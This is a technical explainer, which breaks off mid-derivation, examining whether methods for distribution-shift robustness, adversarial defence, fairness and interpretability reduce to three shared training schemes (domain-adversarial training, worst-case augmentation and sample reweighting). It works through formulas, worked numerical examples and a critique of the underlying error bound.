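# Do robustness, fairness, adversarial defence and interpretability methods share one mathematical core?

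## What does it mean to say that these methods share a mathematical core?

Trustworthy machine learning is the study of how to build models that remain reliable, secure, fair and understandable in real use. Four of its fields developed largely separately: robustness to changed data, defence against adversarial inputs (inputs that someone has altered to cause an error), fairness, and interpretability. Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, surveyed the methods of all four and concluded that many of them change ordinary training in the same few ways. If they are right, a researcher who solves a problem in one field may have solved it in another. But methods can "share" a mathematical core in several senses, and evidence for one sense is often not evidence for another.

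### Ordinary training

A supervised model is a function f with adjustable parameters θ. It takes an input x, such as an image, and returns a prediction f(x;θ). The training data consist of n pairs of an input and its correct label y, and a loss function ℓ measures how far a prediction lies from the label. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the parameters with the lowest average loss on those pairs:

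$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

Statisticians call expected loss "risk", and "empirical" means that the loss is averaged over a sample. Classical learning theory justifies minimising empirical risk by showing that, with enough examples for the model's complexity, a low average loss on the sample implies a low average loss on new data from the same distribution.

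Liu and colleagues give the example of a classifier that has to tell sea turtles from tortoises. Most pictures of sea turtles have a blue background, while tortoises appear against all kinds of backgrounds. A marine biologist would look at the feet or the shell. The formula above does not distinguish the shell from the water, so any feature that lowers the average loss is worth using. Suppose that 95 in 100 turtle pictures show blue water and 5 in 100 tortoise pictures do. A rule that looks only at colour is then right 95% of the time on this collection, but wrong about almost every turtle on a beach. The background is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but the model's users do not want the model to rely on it.

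Further testing on similar pictures would not reveal the problem. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a toy dataset of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network easily classified new images with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes. At least three rules fitted the original data (shape, position and number of white pixels), and the researchers needed a different kind of data to tell which one the network had learned.

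### The four fields

A model is robust to changed data if it stays accurate on data from a new domain that users regard as similar enough to the original. A domain is a source or setting of data with its own distribution. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals it had not seen. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. In domain adaptation, developers already have unlabelled examples from the new domain, whereas in domain generalisation they have none.

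In adversarial robustness, the change is deliberate and usually small. A sticker on a stop sign may mislead a self-driving car, and noise too faint for a person to see can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. The standard definition, which *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021) sets out, replaces the error on an example with the maximum error over a fixed set of allowed alterations. A model therefore succeeds on an image only if it classifies every allowed version correctly, which is a much stricter requirement than good average accuracy in a new hospital. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a literature review, calls robustness ill-defined and distinguishes adversarial robustness from robustness to natural changes.

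Fairness research deals with two failures. The first, outcome discrimination, occurs when a model bases decisions on a sensitive attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, that decisions should not depend on in some specified way. Amazon developed a hiring tool that preferred men, and removing applicants' names did not help because the model could infer gender from the names of all-women colleges. The second, quality disparity, occurs when a model works worse for people who are under-represented in the data, as when a face recogniser trained mostly on white faces makes more mistakes on Asian ones. Success is defined differently under different fairness criteria. Demographic parity requires the same distribution of decisions in every group, while equalised odds requires this only among people with the same true outcome.

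Interpretability methods address a different problem, which is that people often can't tell why a model gave the answer it did, even when the model is accurate. For example, a bank's model rejects an applicant with a medium income, a good credit record and a part-time job, and the applicant wants to know whether a full-time job would have changed the result. Liu and colleagues confine the field to methods that report which features a model used. These include feature attribution, which scores each input feature by how much it contributed to the prediction. A good explanation has to be true of the model and intelligible to its reader. Researchers check whether it is true of the model by masking the reported features and measuring how far the model's performance drops. Checking whether it is intelligible requires human judges, who are expensive, so many researchers instead use measurable stand-ins,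 such as a short list of features or a smooth, connected patch of the image.

### The claim and its scope

Liu and colleagues write that "two significant formulations repeatedly appear" across these topics. One is domain-adversarial training, which trains a representation so that a second model cannot predict the domain or the sensitive attribute from it. The other is worst-case augmentation, which trains on the allowed alteration of each example that raises the loss most. Either formulation, or plain empirical risk minimisation (ERM), can be combined with sample reweighting, which gives some training examples more weight in the loss than others. Liu and colleagues also relate the methods to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions.

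Wang put the point more strongly in an October 2023 essay, *1000 Ideas for Your Next Trustworthy Machine Learning Paper*. He made reweighting a third paradigm and derived the "vast majority" of methods, including those for interpretability, from the three. He wrote of the domain-adversarial family that "the mathematical core remains unchanged; only the specific instantiation varies." The survey limits its claim to "many of the methods discussed here" and concedes that its equation for interpretability gives less mathematical guidance than the others.

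Wang's "vast majority" also depends on what he is counting. The survey leaves out privacy and models that cope with wrong labels. On fairness, it covers how to train for a given criterion but not the long dispute over which criterion is right. It also excludes mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network's parts are wired together to produce a prediction. Another research group could draw the boundary elsewhere, and Wang himself has done so in his teaching. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a conference tutorial by Jindong Wang, Haohan Wang and others, divided the subject into five parts, including privacy.

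Two choices by the survey's authors make convergence more likely. They picked their four topics partly for the "internal connections" among them, and they looked at methods from what they call a data-centric perspective, which locates the problem in the structure of the training data. Methods that treat the data as the problem tend to alter the data, reweight them, or penalise the use of some part of them. The pattern can still be real, but it is less surprising than it would be in a random sample of papers.

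The claim also assumes that nobody can say whether a model is trustworthy without first saying what its stakeholders, the people who use it or live with its decisions, want from it. A model cannot be robust to everything, so a researcher must state the changes it should withstand. Liu and colleagues draw a training set of triangles and circles that a model could separate along either of two boundaries, and which boundary is useful depends on where people will apply the model. Wang's essay gives the example of a turtle in the ocean. The turtle is the signal and the ocean is spurious for someone who wants to identify animals, but the roles are reversed for someone who wants to identify environments. Wang also asks whether it is fair for universities to admit students at equal rates from every region or to hold everyone to one national test.

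The shared formulas leave some terms unspecified. Someone has to supply the domain labels, the set of allowed alterations or the sensitive attribute, and the mathematics doesn't help with that choice. Two fields could use identical formulas and still differ greatly in how hard these terms are to specify. For example, labelling each picture as a photograph or a sketch is easy, but listing every alteration that leaves a stop sign a stop sign is hard.

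### Three readings

The weakest reading is that the methods have a *shared template*, meaning they can all be written in one form. Confirming this would require deriving each method exactly from that form by filling in only a few blanks, which must be specified in advance. A widely used method that fits only after someone adds a new term for it would count against this reading.

The trouble is that templates are cheap. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, worked with a very general one, a loss to minimise plus a list of requirements:

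$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D_0}\big[\ell_0(f(x;\theta),y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D_i}\big[\ell_i(f(x;\theta),y)\big]\le c_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,m$$

Here E is the average over a data distribution, and each requirement i has its own distribution, loss and ceiling c. For fairness, the extra loss measures how much changing the gender in a person's record changes the output. For adversarial robustness, the extra distribution consists of attacked inputs and the loss is the usual one. Both requirements fit this form easily, although Chamon and Ribeiro remark that fairness involves more than invariance, the property that something about a model stays the same under a specified set of changes.

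Many other problems also fit this form. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) applies a closely related form, in which requirements must hold at practically every data point, to accuracy on rare events, rotated images and gender in credit decisions. It also applies it to the ordinary fine-tuning of a language model, where the requirement is a minimum probability for a correct answer and the loss keeps the model near its starting point. Sharing this form does not show that fine-tuning and credit discrimination have much to do with each other. The same fields also fit other forms. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) casts fairness auditing, robustness verification, the generation of explanations and even attacks on privacy as problems of decision variables, objectives and constraints. If the same fields fit several forms,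 fitting one of them is weak evidence that it is the core.

Similar-looking formulas can also behave differently. A developer may impose a requirement as a hard limit or add a penalty for breaking it, and the two formulas look nearly alike. Chamon and Ribeiro point out that the usual guarantees for a penalised loss apply to the total, so they don't show whether the model meets the requirement. The difference can be serious for neural networks, because the mathematical result that links penalties to limits in simpler problems need not hold.

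A template earns its keep when it leads to methods that work and that people would otherwise have missed. Representation learning, the study of how to turn raw data into useful internal codes, has a good example. Alshammari, Hershey and colleagues (2025), in *I-Con*, wrote over 23 of its methods as one loss:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid i)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid i)\big)$$

For each data point i, the distribution p gives the neighbours the point should have, q gives the neighbours it has in the learned representation, and the KL divergence measures the mismatch. Different choices of p and q yield clustering, dimension reduction or ordinary classification, which the group proved in 15 theorems. They then arranged the methods in a table, found gaps, and built a new image-clustering method by borrowing from neighbouring entries. On ImageNet-1K, with a medium-sized network, it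 grouped 64.75% of images correctly, against 58.62% for the best earlier method. Part of that gain came from the basic design and about two points came from the borrowed refinements, but the table still led to a successful prediction. Liu and colleagues, who mostly sort methods by inspection rather than proof, say their summary also has the potential to predict future methods. Wang's essay promises more than a thousand paper ideas from combining the paradigms with one another and with new applications, but the test is whether a method carried over from one field beats what the receiving field already had, not how many papers are possible.

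A *shared theorem* asks for more, namely a single result that holds in all the fields and tells a researcher something about each. Chamon and Ribeiro have one. They proved that if a class of models is learnable in the ordinary sense, it is also learnable under requirements of the kind above, from a number of examples proportional to

$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^{2}}$$

where d measures the richness of the class, ε is the tolerated error and δ the tolerated chance of failure. The theorem covers fair and robust classifiers alike. It says how many examples suffice and nothing about why models turn out unfair or fragile. It is sensitive to definitions as well. Their definition demanded only that the loss be not much higher than the best possible; Boero and colleagues, a group that includes both Chamon and Ribeiro, also ruled out a loss that is deceptively low, and found that for pointwise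 requirements the usual condition for learnability no longer suffices. A shared theorem stands if its assumptions hold in every field it is supposed to cover, and one field where they fail is enough to shrink it. Liu and colleagues point to a theorem of this type in Wang's earlier work, a "unified generalization error bound", from which they say both of their formulas follow.

The strongest reading is that the failures have a *shared cause*, so curing one helps cure the others. Liu and colleagues hypothesise that in every field "the models are not learning the desired features". Geirhos and colleagues proposed much the same in 2020, calling it shortcut learning. They thought it explained adversarial examples "at least partly", and some problems of fairness but not all. Later versions of the idea tend to drop these reservations. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie concluded in *Be Persistent* (2024)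 that a common cause should permit a unified solution.

The claim that these failures share a cause, reliance on spurious features, is about what happens to a model when someone intervenes on it, so rewriting equations cannot settle it. The right experiment is to train a model against one failure, keep the data and ordinary accuracy comparable, and measure the other failures. These controls matter because a better model may improve on everything at once for reasons unrelated to spurious features. Improvement in the other failures would support a shared cause, while no change or a worse result would count against it.

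In *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) also put the fields into one form. They describe each as a demand for stability under its own set of changes: to a person's sensitive attribute for fairness, to the environment for robustness, and to irrelevant details for explanation. They argue that these demands can conflict, and that causal knowledge is needed to reconcile them. Such a conflict would undercut the useful half of the shared-cause reading, the promise that work on one failure helps with the others. It would not show that the failures have separate origins, since two failures can have one source and need different remedies.

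## Which three training schemes are said to cover the field?

Each of the three training schemes alters a different part of the ERM formula. Domain-adversarial training subtracts a term from the loss, worst-case augmentation changes the input on which the model has to succeed, and sample reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a factor. Most of the best-known methods appeared between 2015 and 2020. Some match the general formulas exactly, and others only after a correction.

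### Domain-adversarial training

The first k layers of a neural network turn an input into a list of numbers, its representation, written f_k(x;θ). The remaining layers turn the representation into a prediction. Domain-adversarial training adds a second model h, with its own parameters φ, which receives only the representation and predicts some property d of the example, such as whether it is a photograph or a sketch. The main network then trains on

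$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),y_i\big)-\lambda\,\ell\big(h(f_k(x_i;\theta);\varphi),d_i\big)\Big]$$

while the second model trains on

$$\min_{\varphi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(h(f_k(x_i;\theta);\varphi),d_i\big)$$

The first term of the upper formula is the ERM loss on the task. The second term subtracts the second model's loss, so the main network does better when the second model does worse. The number λ sets the weight of the second term, and with λ = 0 the formula reduces to ERM.

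Training alternates between two steps. In one, θ stays fixed and the second model gets better at predicting d. In the other, φ stays fixed and the main network changes its representation to lower the task loss and raise the second model's loss. Both steps are necessary. If the second model never updated, the main network could swap its codes for photographs and sketches, and the second model would get every image's domain wrong even though the representation still encoded it. When the second model does update, it learns the new codes and its loss drops again. Its loss stays high only if the representation contains little information about d.

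In a small example, λ is 0.5 and d has two equally common values. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the right answer. One representation has a task loss of 0.20 and an attribute loss of 0.10, so the second model typically gives the true attribute a probability of about 90%. The objective is 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15. Another representation has a task loss of 0.30 and an attribute loss of 0.69, which is the loss from giving each value a probability of 50%. Its objective is 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.69 = −0.045. Training therefore favours the representation that hides the attribute, even though it is worse at the task. The order would reverse if λ were below about 0.17. The formula doesn't determine how much accuracy is worth giving up, so the developer has to decide.

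Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) described the best-known version, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. Their problem was domain adaptation, so d records whether an example comes from the labelled source domain or the unlabelled target domain. Only source examples contribute to the task loss. Liu and colleagues write it as a sum over both domains, which must be a slip, because the target examples have no label y.

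DANN merges the two steps into one. Networks learn from gradients, which measure how fast the loss changes with each parameter, and training software passes them backwards from the output towards the input. Ganin and colleagues inserted a "gradient reversal layer" between the representation and the second model. This layer passes numbers forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradients on their way back. Training therefore adjusts the second model to lower its loss and the layers beneath it to raise that loss.

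One demonstration of gradient reversal used two interlocking crescents of points. The training data were 300 labelled points and 300 unlabelled points from the same crescents rotated by 35 degrees. A standard network with 15 hidden neurons separated the original crescents but made mistakes on the rotated ones. The same network with gradient reversal classified both sets perfectly.

Changing the meaning of d gives methods for other problems. In domain generalisation, d says which of several training domains an example came from. In fairness, d is a sensitive attribute. Edwards and Storkey (2015) made this substitution in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, with a loss of the form

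$$L = a\,C + b\,D + c\,E$$

C measures how badly a decoder reconstructs the input from the representation, D is minus the second model's loss on the sensitive attribute, and E is the task loss. Setting a = 0 and dividing by c gives exactly the domain-adversarial formula, with λ = b/c. They tested the method on census records of 45,222 people, predicting whether each person earned over $50,000, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They also used it to remove surnames printed on photographs of faces. That problem has no task label, so c = 0, and it concerns privacy rather than fairness.

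Edwards and Storkey name domain-adversarial training as the inspiration for their method and remark that the values of a sensitive attribute can be thought of as domains. Their method was therefore not an independent invention, although Liu and colleagues describe most of the methods that way. The two methods use the same mathematics, but because one inspired the other, the match is poor evidence that separate fields reached the same answer independently.

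The method is also delicate to train. A representation that is the same for everyone hides the attribute completely, and only the other terms of the loss prevent this outcome. Edwards and Storkey also found that the main network gets weak gradients when the second model predicts the attribute too well, and uninformative gradients when it predicts the attribute badly. Pausing the second model's training when its accuracy passed 90%, and the main network's training when that accuracy fell below 60%, sometimes helped. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) kept the same general design, under the name LAFTR, and worked out which objectives for the second model suit which kinds of fairness.

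Sometimes nobody has labels for d. For example, a developer may suspect that a model relies on texture but have no record of which images have misleading textures. In *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) computed a summary of each image's texture from how often pairs of grey levels occur together. They then used reversed gradients to train a representation that does not reveal the summary. Here d is the summary, which a program can compute from the image, so the formula still fits. The formula does not fit the paper's alternative method, which removes the texture component by geometric projection and has no adversary.

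Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) dispensed with d altogether in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*. Their second model sees one small patch of the image at a time and predicts the ordinary label, turtle or tortoise. A patch of blue water may be enough for that, whereas recognising the shape of a shell takes several patches together. Penalising the patches that predict the label is meant to push the network towards shape. The formula now has y where d used to be, for both models. (In the survey's version of this case, the main network's formula still has d while the second model's has y.)

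This substitution requires the second model to be weak, because the main network has to predict the label while preventing the second model from predicting it. If the second model could do everything the main network's upper layers can, the two losses would be equal and the objective would shrink to (1 − λ) times the task loss. At λ = 1, the value the group used in its experiments on handwritten digits, the objective would be zero. DANN needs a strong second model, because the error bound behind it requires one that can draw at least every distinction the label predictor can. *1000 Ideas for Your Next Trustworthy Machine Learning Paper*, Wang's essay, suggests upgrading the domain classifier with modern techniques as a source of new papers. This is reasonable for domain adaptation but could ruin a debiasing method.

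Researchers have to find out by experiment how weak the second model should be. On photographs with altered colours and textures, the patch penalty raised average accuracy from 63.9% to 66.3%. Applying the penalty one layer higher, where each location covers more of the image, lowered accuracy to 62.9%. But the higher layer worked slightly better on a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

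Researchers still train against a second model, but they have become more selective about what to hide from it. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Conditional Feature Alignment for Cross-Domain Counting*, worked on models that count objects in images. If the target images are more crowded than the source images, making the two sets of representations indistinguishable would remove information about crowding, which the model has to measure. They therefore compare only similar regions, such as foreground with foreground or regions of similar density. The target images have no annotations, so they use the model's own density estimates to decide which regions are similar. They also add a penalty for inconsistent outputs on the full image. The method clearly derives from DANN, but the original formula does not include the conditions.

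### Worst-case augmentation

Worst-case augmentation keeps the ordinary loss and moves the input:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{x':\,\mathrm{dist}(x',x_i)\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f(x';\theta),y_i\big)$$

The altered input x′ can be any input within distance ε of the original. For images, a common measure of distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. When ε = 0, x′ must equal the original, so the formula reduces to ERM.

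A model with two inputs shows what the maximum does. Suppose its score is 3a − 2b and a positive score means "turtle". At a = 1, b = 1 the score is 1. An attacker who may move each input by up to 0.1 does the most damage by lowering a to 0.9 and raising b to 1.1, which reduces the score to 2.7 − 2.2 = 0.5. In general, the score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. A model that used only a, with weight 1, would also score 1 on the original input but would fall only to 0.9. On this example, the two models have the same loss under ERM, but the one that uses only a has the lower loss under worst-case training. Because the weights add up, changes too small to see can also do a lot of damage when there are many inputs. With 1,000 inputs that each have a weight of 1 or −1, moving every input by 0.01 can shift the score by 10.

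Neural networks are not linear, so finding the maximum takes a search. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) splits the formula into an inner problem, attacking the network, and an outer problem, training it on the inputs the attack finds. The simplest attack changes each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, which gives the exact maximum for the linear score above. The paper's stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many smaller steps and returns to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. Training on the resulting inputs is called adversarial training.

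The method guarantees that no allowed attack can fool the model if the search finds the highest loss in the allowed region and that loss is low. But the search cannot show that the high loss it finds is the highest. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the losses it reached were closely bunched. They took this as evidence that gradient-based attacks would not find much higher losses.

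The same formula covers other alterations. Wang proposes using the hardest version of any ordinary augmentation, such as rotation, instead of a random one. His own method, representation self-challenging (RSC), alters the representation rather than the image by removing the features the network relied on most. Wang writes that choosing the hardest version "guarantees at least equivalent performance" to choosing randomly. However, the mathematics guarantees only that the worst loss is at least as high as the average loss over the same alterations, not that the network will be at least as accurate on new data.

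Methods that use a generative model to turn photographs into sketches match less closely. Liu and colleagues place them in the same family, but their formula for these methods averages over generated images instead of taking a maximum.

### Adding a consistency term

Worst-case augmentation pairs each original input x with an altered version x′, so a developer can train the network to treat the two alike by penalising the distance D between their outputs. In slides for their 2023 tutorial, Wang and Wang argue that such a penalty can make the second model of domain-adversarial training unnecessary. The penalty is also stricter, because it applies to each pair, while the second model only compares one collection of representations with another. If altered turtles landed where original tortoises had been and vice versa, the second model would not detect the swap, but the penalty would increase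 for every mismatched pair.

Liu and colleagues write the combined scheme as the worst-case loss plus λD. They then obtain three well-known defences from it: adversarial training when λ = 0, TRADES when D is the KL divergence, and adversarial logit pairing (ALP) when D is the squared distance. Only the first of these is exact. TRADES comes from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* by Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), and ALP from *Adversarial Logit Pairing* by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018). To cover all three, the formula has to become

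$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(1-a)\,\ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),y_i\big)+a\,\ell\big(f(x_i';\theta),y_i\big)+\lambda\,D\big(f(x_i;\theta),f(x_i';\theta)\big)\Big]$$

together with a separate rule for choosing x′. The weight a and the choice of rule are two blanks that the survey's version does not have.

| Method | Weight a on the altered input | Rule for choosing x′ | Distance D |
|---|---|---|---|
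| Adversarial training | 1 | Raise the loss on the true label | None (λ = 0) |
| TRADES | 0 | Make the two outputs disagree | Classification loss between the two outputs |
| Adversarial logit pairing | ½ | Attack the label; on ImageNet, steer towards a chosen wrong label | Squared distance between logits, the scores before conversion to probabilities |

Zhang and colleagues split the errors under attack into ordinary errors and correct answers so close to the decision boundary that an attacker can push them across. Reducing one kind can increase the other. In their example, the correct label alternates between stripes of width ε. A perfect classifier makes no ordinary errors, but an attacker can defeat it on every input. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attacker. TRADES therefore has separate terms for accuracy on unaltered inputs and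 distance from the boundary, and λ sets the balance between them. When Zhang and colleagues raised λ from 0.1 to 5 on small photographs, accuracy under attack rose from 27% to 51%, while accuracy on unaltered inputs fell from 91% to 82%. The consistency term doesn't use the label y, so TRADES can also learn from unlabelled images, which the survey's formula doesn't allow because it requires a label for every altered input.

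ALP shows what goes wrong when the search for the maximum is weak. Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, compared with 3.9% for their version of adversarial training without pairing. Their attacks took at most 10 steps. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran up to 1,000 steps on the released model and reduced its accuracy to 0.6%. Kannan and colleagues replied that their figures came from different, unreleased models. ALP had made the loss bumpier around each image, so the attack needed more steps but still succeeded. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) found that ALP may add some robustness, especially together with adversarial training, but much less than Kannan and colleagues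 had claimed.

Liu and colleagues list ALP in a family of methods that has "demonstrated its empirical strength". Fitting a formula is apparently weak evidence that a defence works. Engstrom and colleagues also identify ways ALP departs from the min-max formula, including its use of unaltered images and of attacks aimed at one wrong label, but they do not show that these departures caused the failure.

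### Sample reweighting

Sample reweighting multiplies each loss by a factor α:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha(x_i,y_i,\theta)\,\ell\big(f(x_i;\theta),y_i\big)$$

The factor may depend on the input, the label and the current state of the model. With α = 1 everywhere, this is ERM.

Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on each of 95 majority examples and 2.0 on each of 5 minority examples. The ordinary average is (9.5 + 10)/100 = 0.195, which looks fine. If the two groups count equally, the average is (0.1 + 2.0)/2 = 1.05. This weighting sets α to about 0.53 for each majority example and 10 for each minority example. A second model has a loss of 0.2 on the majority and 0.8 on the minority. Its ordinary average is 0.23 and its reweighted average is 0.5, so it is worse than the first model under ERM but better under reweighting.

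Researchers have set α in several ways. Wang and Wang mention group DRO, which concentrates on groups with high loss. Adversarially reweighted learning uses another model to find the examples that need more weight. Learning from failures trains a second model that exaggerates its own early predictions, then uses it to decide which examples the main model should concentrate on. This method assumes that the features a network learns early are often spurious. Reweighting also combines easily with the other schemes. For example, Wang's W2D method removes the most predictive features and gives more weight to high-loss examples.

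The reweighting formula describes a separate scheme only if α is restricted, and the general formula includes no such restriction. If α can be any function of the example and the model, a developer could set it to the worst-case loss divided by the ordinary loss. The weighted loss would then equal the worst-case loss, making adversarial training a kind of reweighting. In the linear example, with the usual logistic loss, the ordinary loss is 0.31 at a score of 1 and the worst-case loss is 0.47 at a score of 0.5, so α would be about 1.5. Practical methods avoid this by tying α to a group or to the current loss and usually holding it fixed while the model updates.

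### How much of each field the schemes reach

Even in domain adaptation, where DANN originated, domain-adversarial training is one approach among several. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (Jiang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) places it under one of five headings, alongside statistics matching, hypothesis adversarial learning, domain translation and semi-supervised learning. Statistics matching has the same aim as DANN but compares the two sets of representations directly, for instance by their means, so it fits DANN's scheme only if a distance measure is allowed to replace the second model. In fairness research, Liu and colleagues describe a branch of methods that impose explicit constraints, without deriving them from any of the three formulas.

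Sorting methods by inspection can also give inconsistent results. Wang and Wang's slides list LAFTR under augmentation, although it trains an adversary to predict the sensitive attribute from the representation, which is the defining feature of the domain-adversarial family.

An obvious way to apply DANN to adversarial defence is to treat original and attacked images as two domains. Researchers have tried this, but Liu and colleagues report that these defences "do not seem to have shown" much benefit. For interpretability, they adapt the worst-case formula to search for an informative input while the model's parameters stay fixed, so the formula no longer describes a way of training.

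| Field | Scheme | What is plugged in | Named method | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain adaptation | Domain-adversarial | d = source or target domain | DANN (2015) | Exact |
| Domain adaptation | Domain-adversarial | d = domain, compared within matching conditions | Conditional feature alignment (2025) | Needs added conditions and a consistency term |
| Domain generalisation | Domain-adversarial | d = one of several training domains | Multi-domain versions of DANN | Exact |
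| Domain generalisation | Worst-case augmentation | Removal of the most predictive features | RSC (2020) | Alters the representation instead of x |
| Debiasing | Domain-adversarial | A second model that sees only patches; y in place of d | Patch-wise adversarial regularisation (2019) | **Forced:** works only if the second model is weak |
| Adversarial defence | Domain-adversarial | d = original or attacked | None established | **Nearly empty:** tried, with little benefit |
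| Adversarial defence | Worst-case augmentation | Pixel changes of at most ε | Adversarial training (2017) | Exact |
| Adversarial defence | Worst-case augmentation with consistency | A distance between two outputs | ALP (2018), TRADES (2019) | **Forced:** needs two more blanks |
| Fairness, outcome discrimination | Domain-adversarial | d = sensitive attribute | Edwards and Storkey's method (2015), LAFTR (2018) | Exact for Edwards and Storkey without the reconstruction term |
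| Fairness, outcome discrimination | Worst-case augmentation | Generated or edited records | None that seeks the worst case | **Empty** in the survey's account |
| Fairness, quality disparity | Sample reweighting | α set by group or by current loss | Group DRO, adversarially reweighted learning | Exact, if α is restricted |
| Interpretability | Worst-case augmentation | An explanation score in place of the loss | Activation maximisation | **Forced:** trains nothing |
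| Interpretability | Domain-adversarial, sample reweighting | Nothing | None | **Empty** |

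## Do the three schemes follow from one theorem?

Liu and colleagues trace their formulas to an earlier error bound, which Haohan Wang, Huang and colleagues derived in *Toward Learning Human-aligned Cross-domain Robust Models by Countering Misaligned Features* (2022) for a model trained on one distribution and used on another. Of the three schemes, only worst-case augmentation follows directly from this bound. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the highest expected loss over a chosen set of data distributions, is a better candidate for a common theorem. Its formula produces both worst-case augmentation and sample reweighting, but not domain-adversarial training.

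### The 2022 bound

The guarantee from classical learning theory can be written as a bound: a model's error on new data is at most its training error plus a term φ, which shrinks as the number of examples grows. Wang, Huang and colleagues add a term c(θ) for new data that come from a different distribution, the target distribution. They suppose that two rules give the right label on all the training data. One is the rule people have in mind, such as looking at the shell, and it is right on the target data too. The other relies on misaligned features, their name for spurious features, such as the colour of the background. With probability at least 1 − δ,

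$$\mathrm{err}_{\text{target}}(\theta)\ \le\ \mathrm{err}_{\text{train}}(\theta)+c(\theta)+\phi$$

$$c(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[f(x_i;\theta)=y_i\big]\ \max_{x'\in M(x_i)}\mathbf 1\big[f(x';\theta)\ne y_i\big]$$

The symbol **1**[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. M(x) contains every version of x in which only the misaligned features differ. So c(θ) is the share of training examples that the model gets right but would get wrong against some other background.

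Suppose a model classifies 95 of 100 training images correctly, and 60 of those answers depend on the background. The training error is 0.05 and c(θ) is 0.60, so the bound is 0.65 plus φ. If the developer is choosing among N possible models, φ can be √((ln N + ln(1/δ))/2n). With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, φ is about 0.22 for 100 images, which brings the bound to 0.87. With 10,000 images in the same proportions, φ falls to about 0.02 and the bound to 0.67. Collecting more data of the same kind can't bring the bound below 0.65. This version of φ is useless for real networks, because a network with a million 32-bit parameters would need about 11 million images to bring φ below 1. The bound also allows subtler measures of complexity.

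The proof recounts the training error, treating an answer as correct only if it stays correct under every change to the misaligned features. This leaves 35 correct answers and a strict error of 0.65. The proof then applies classical theory to the strict error, and this step has a gap. Classical theory relates a sample to the distribution it came from, but here the sample comes from the training distribution and the error is measured on the target distribution. Suppose a model ignores the background, recognises the shells of common turtles, and gets a rare species wrong that makes up 5 in 100 training pictures. Its training error is 0.05 and c(θ) is 0. If every target picture shows the rare species, the model is always wrong and the bound fails. The assumptions, as the paper explains them in words, allow this case. The bound therefore needs the further condition that the mix of shells stays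 the same and only the backgrounds change.

### From the bound to the three schemes

Worst-case augmentation is the easiest to derive. Leaving the image unchanged is an allowed alteration, so an example that the model already gets wrong also counts as wrong in its worst version. The share of examples that the model gets wrong in at least one allowed version is therefore the training error plus c(θ), or 5 + 60 out of 100. Replacing the count of errors with an ordinary loss gives the worst-case formula, with the altered input x′ drawn from M(x), so background changes replace small pixel changes. Adversarial training also fits if the misaligned features are patterns too faint for people to see.

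In the paper's account of domain-adversarial training, the second model applies the misaligned rule to the representation. Wang, Huang and colleagues show in their appendix that c(θ) is at most this second model's worst-case error, and conclude that training should minimise the task loss minus the second model's loss. The minus sign doesn't follow from the bound, because a small error guarantees a small c(θ), and subtracting the loss pushes the error up. There is a good reason to push it up, which is that a model can't use information its representation lacks, but that reason doesn't come from the inequality.

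Another theorem in the same paper offers a better route:

$$c(\theta)\ \le\ D+q(\theta)$$

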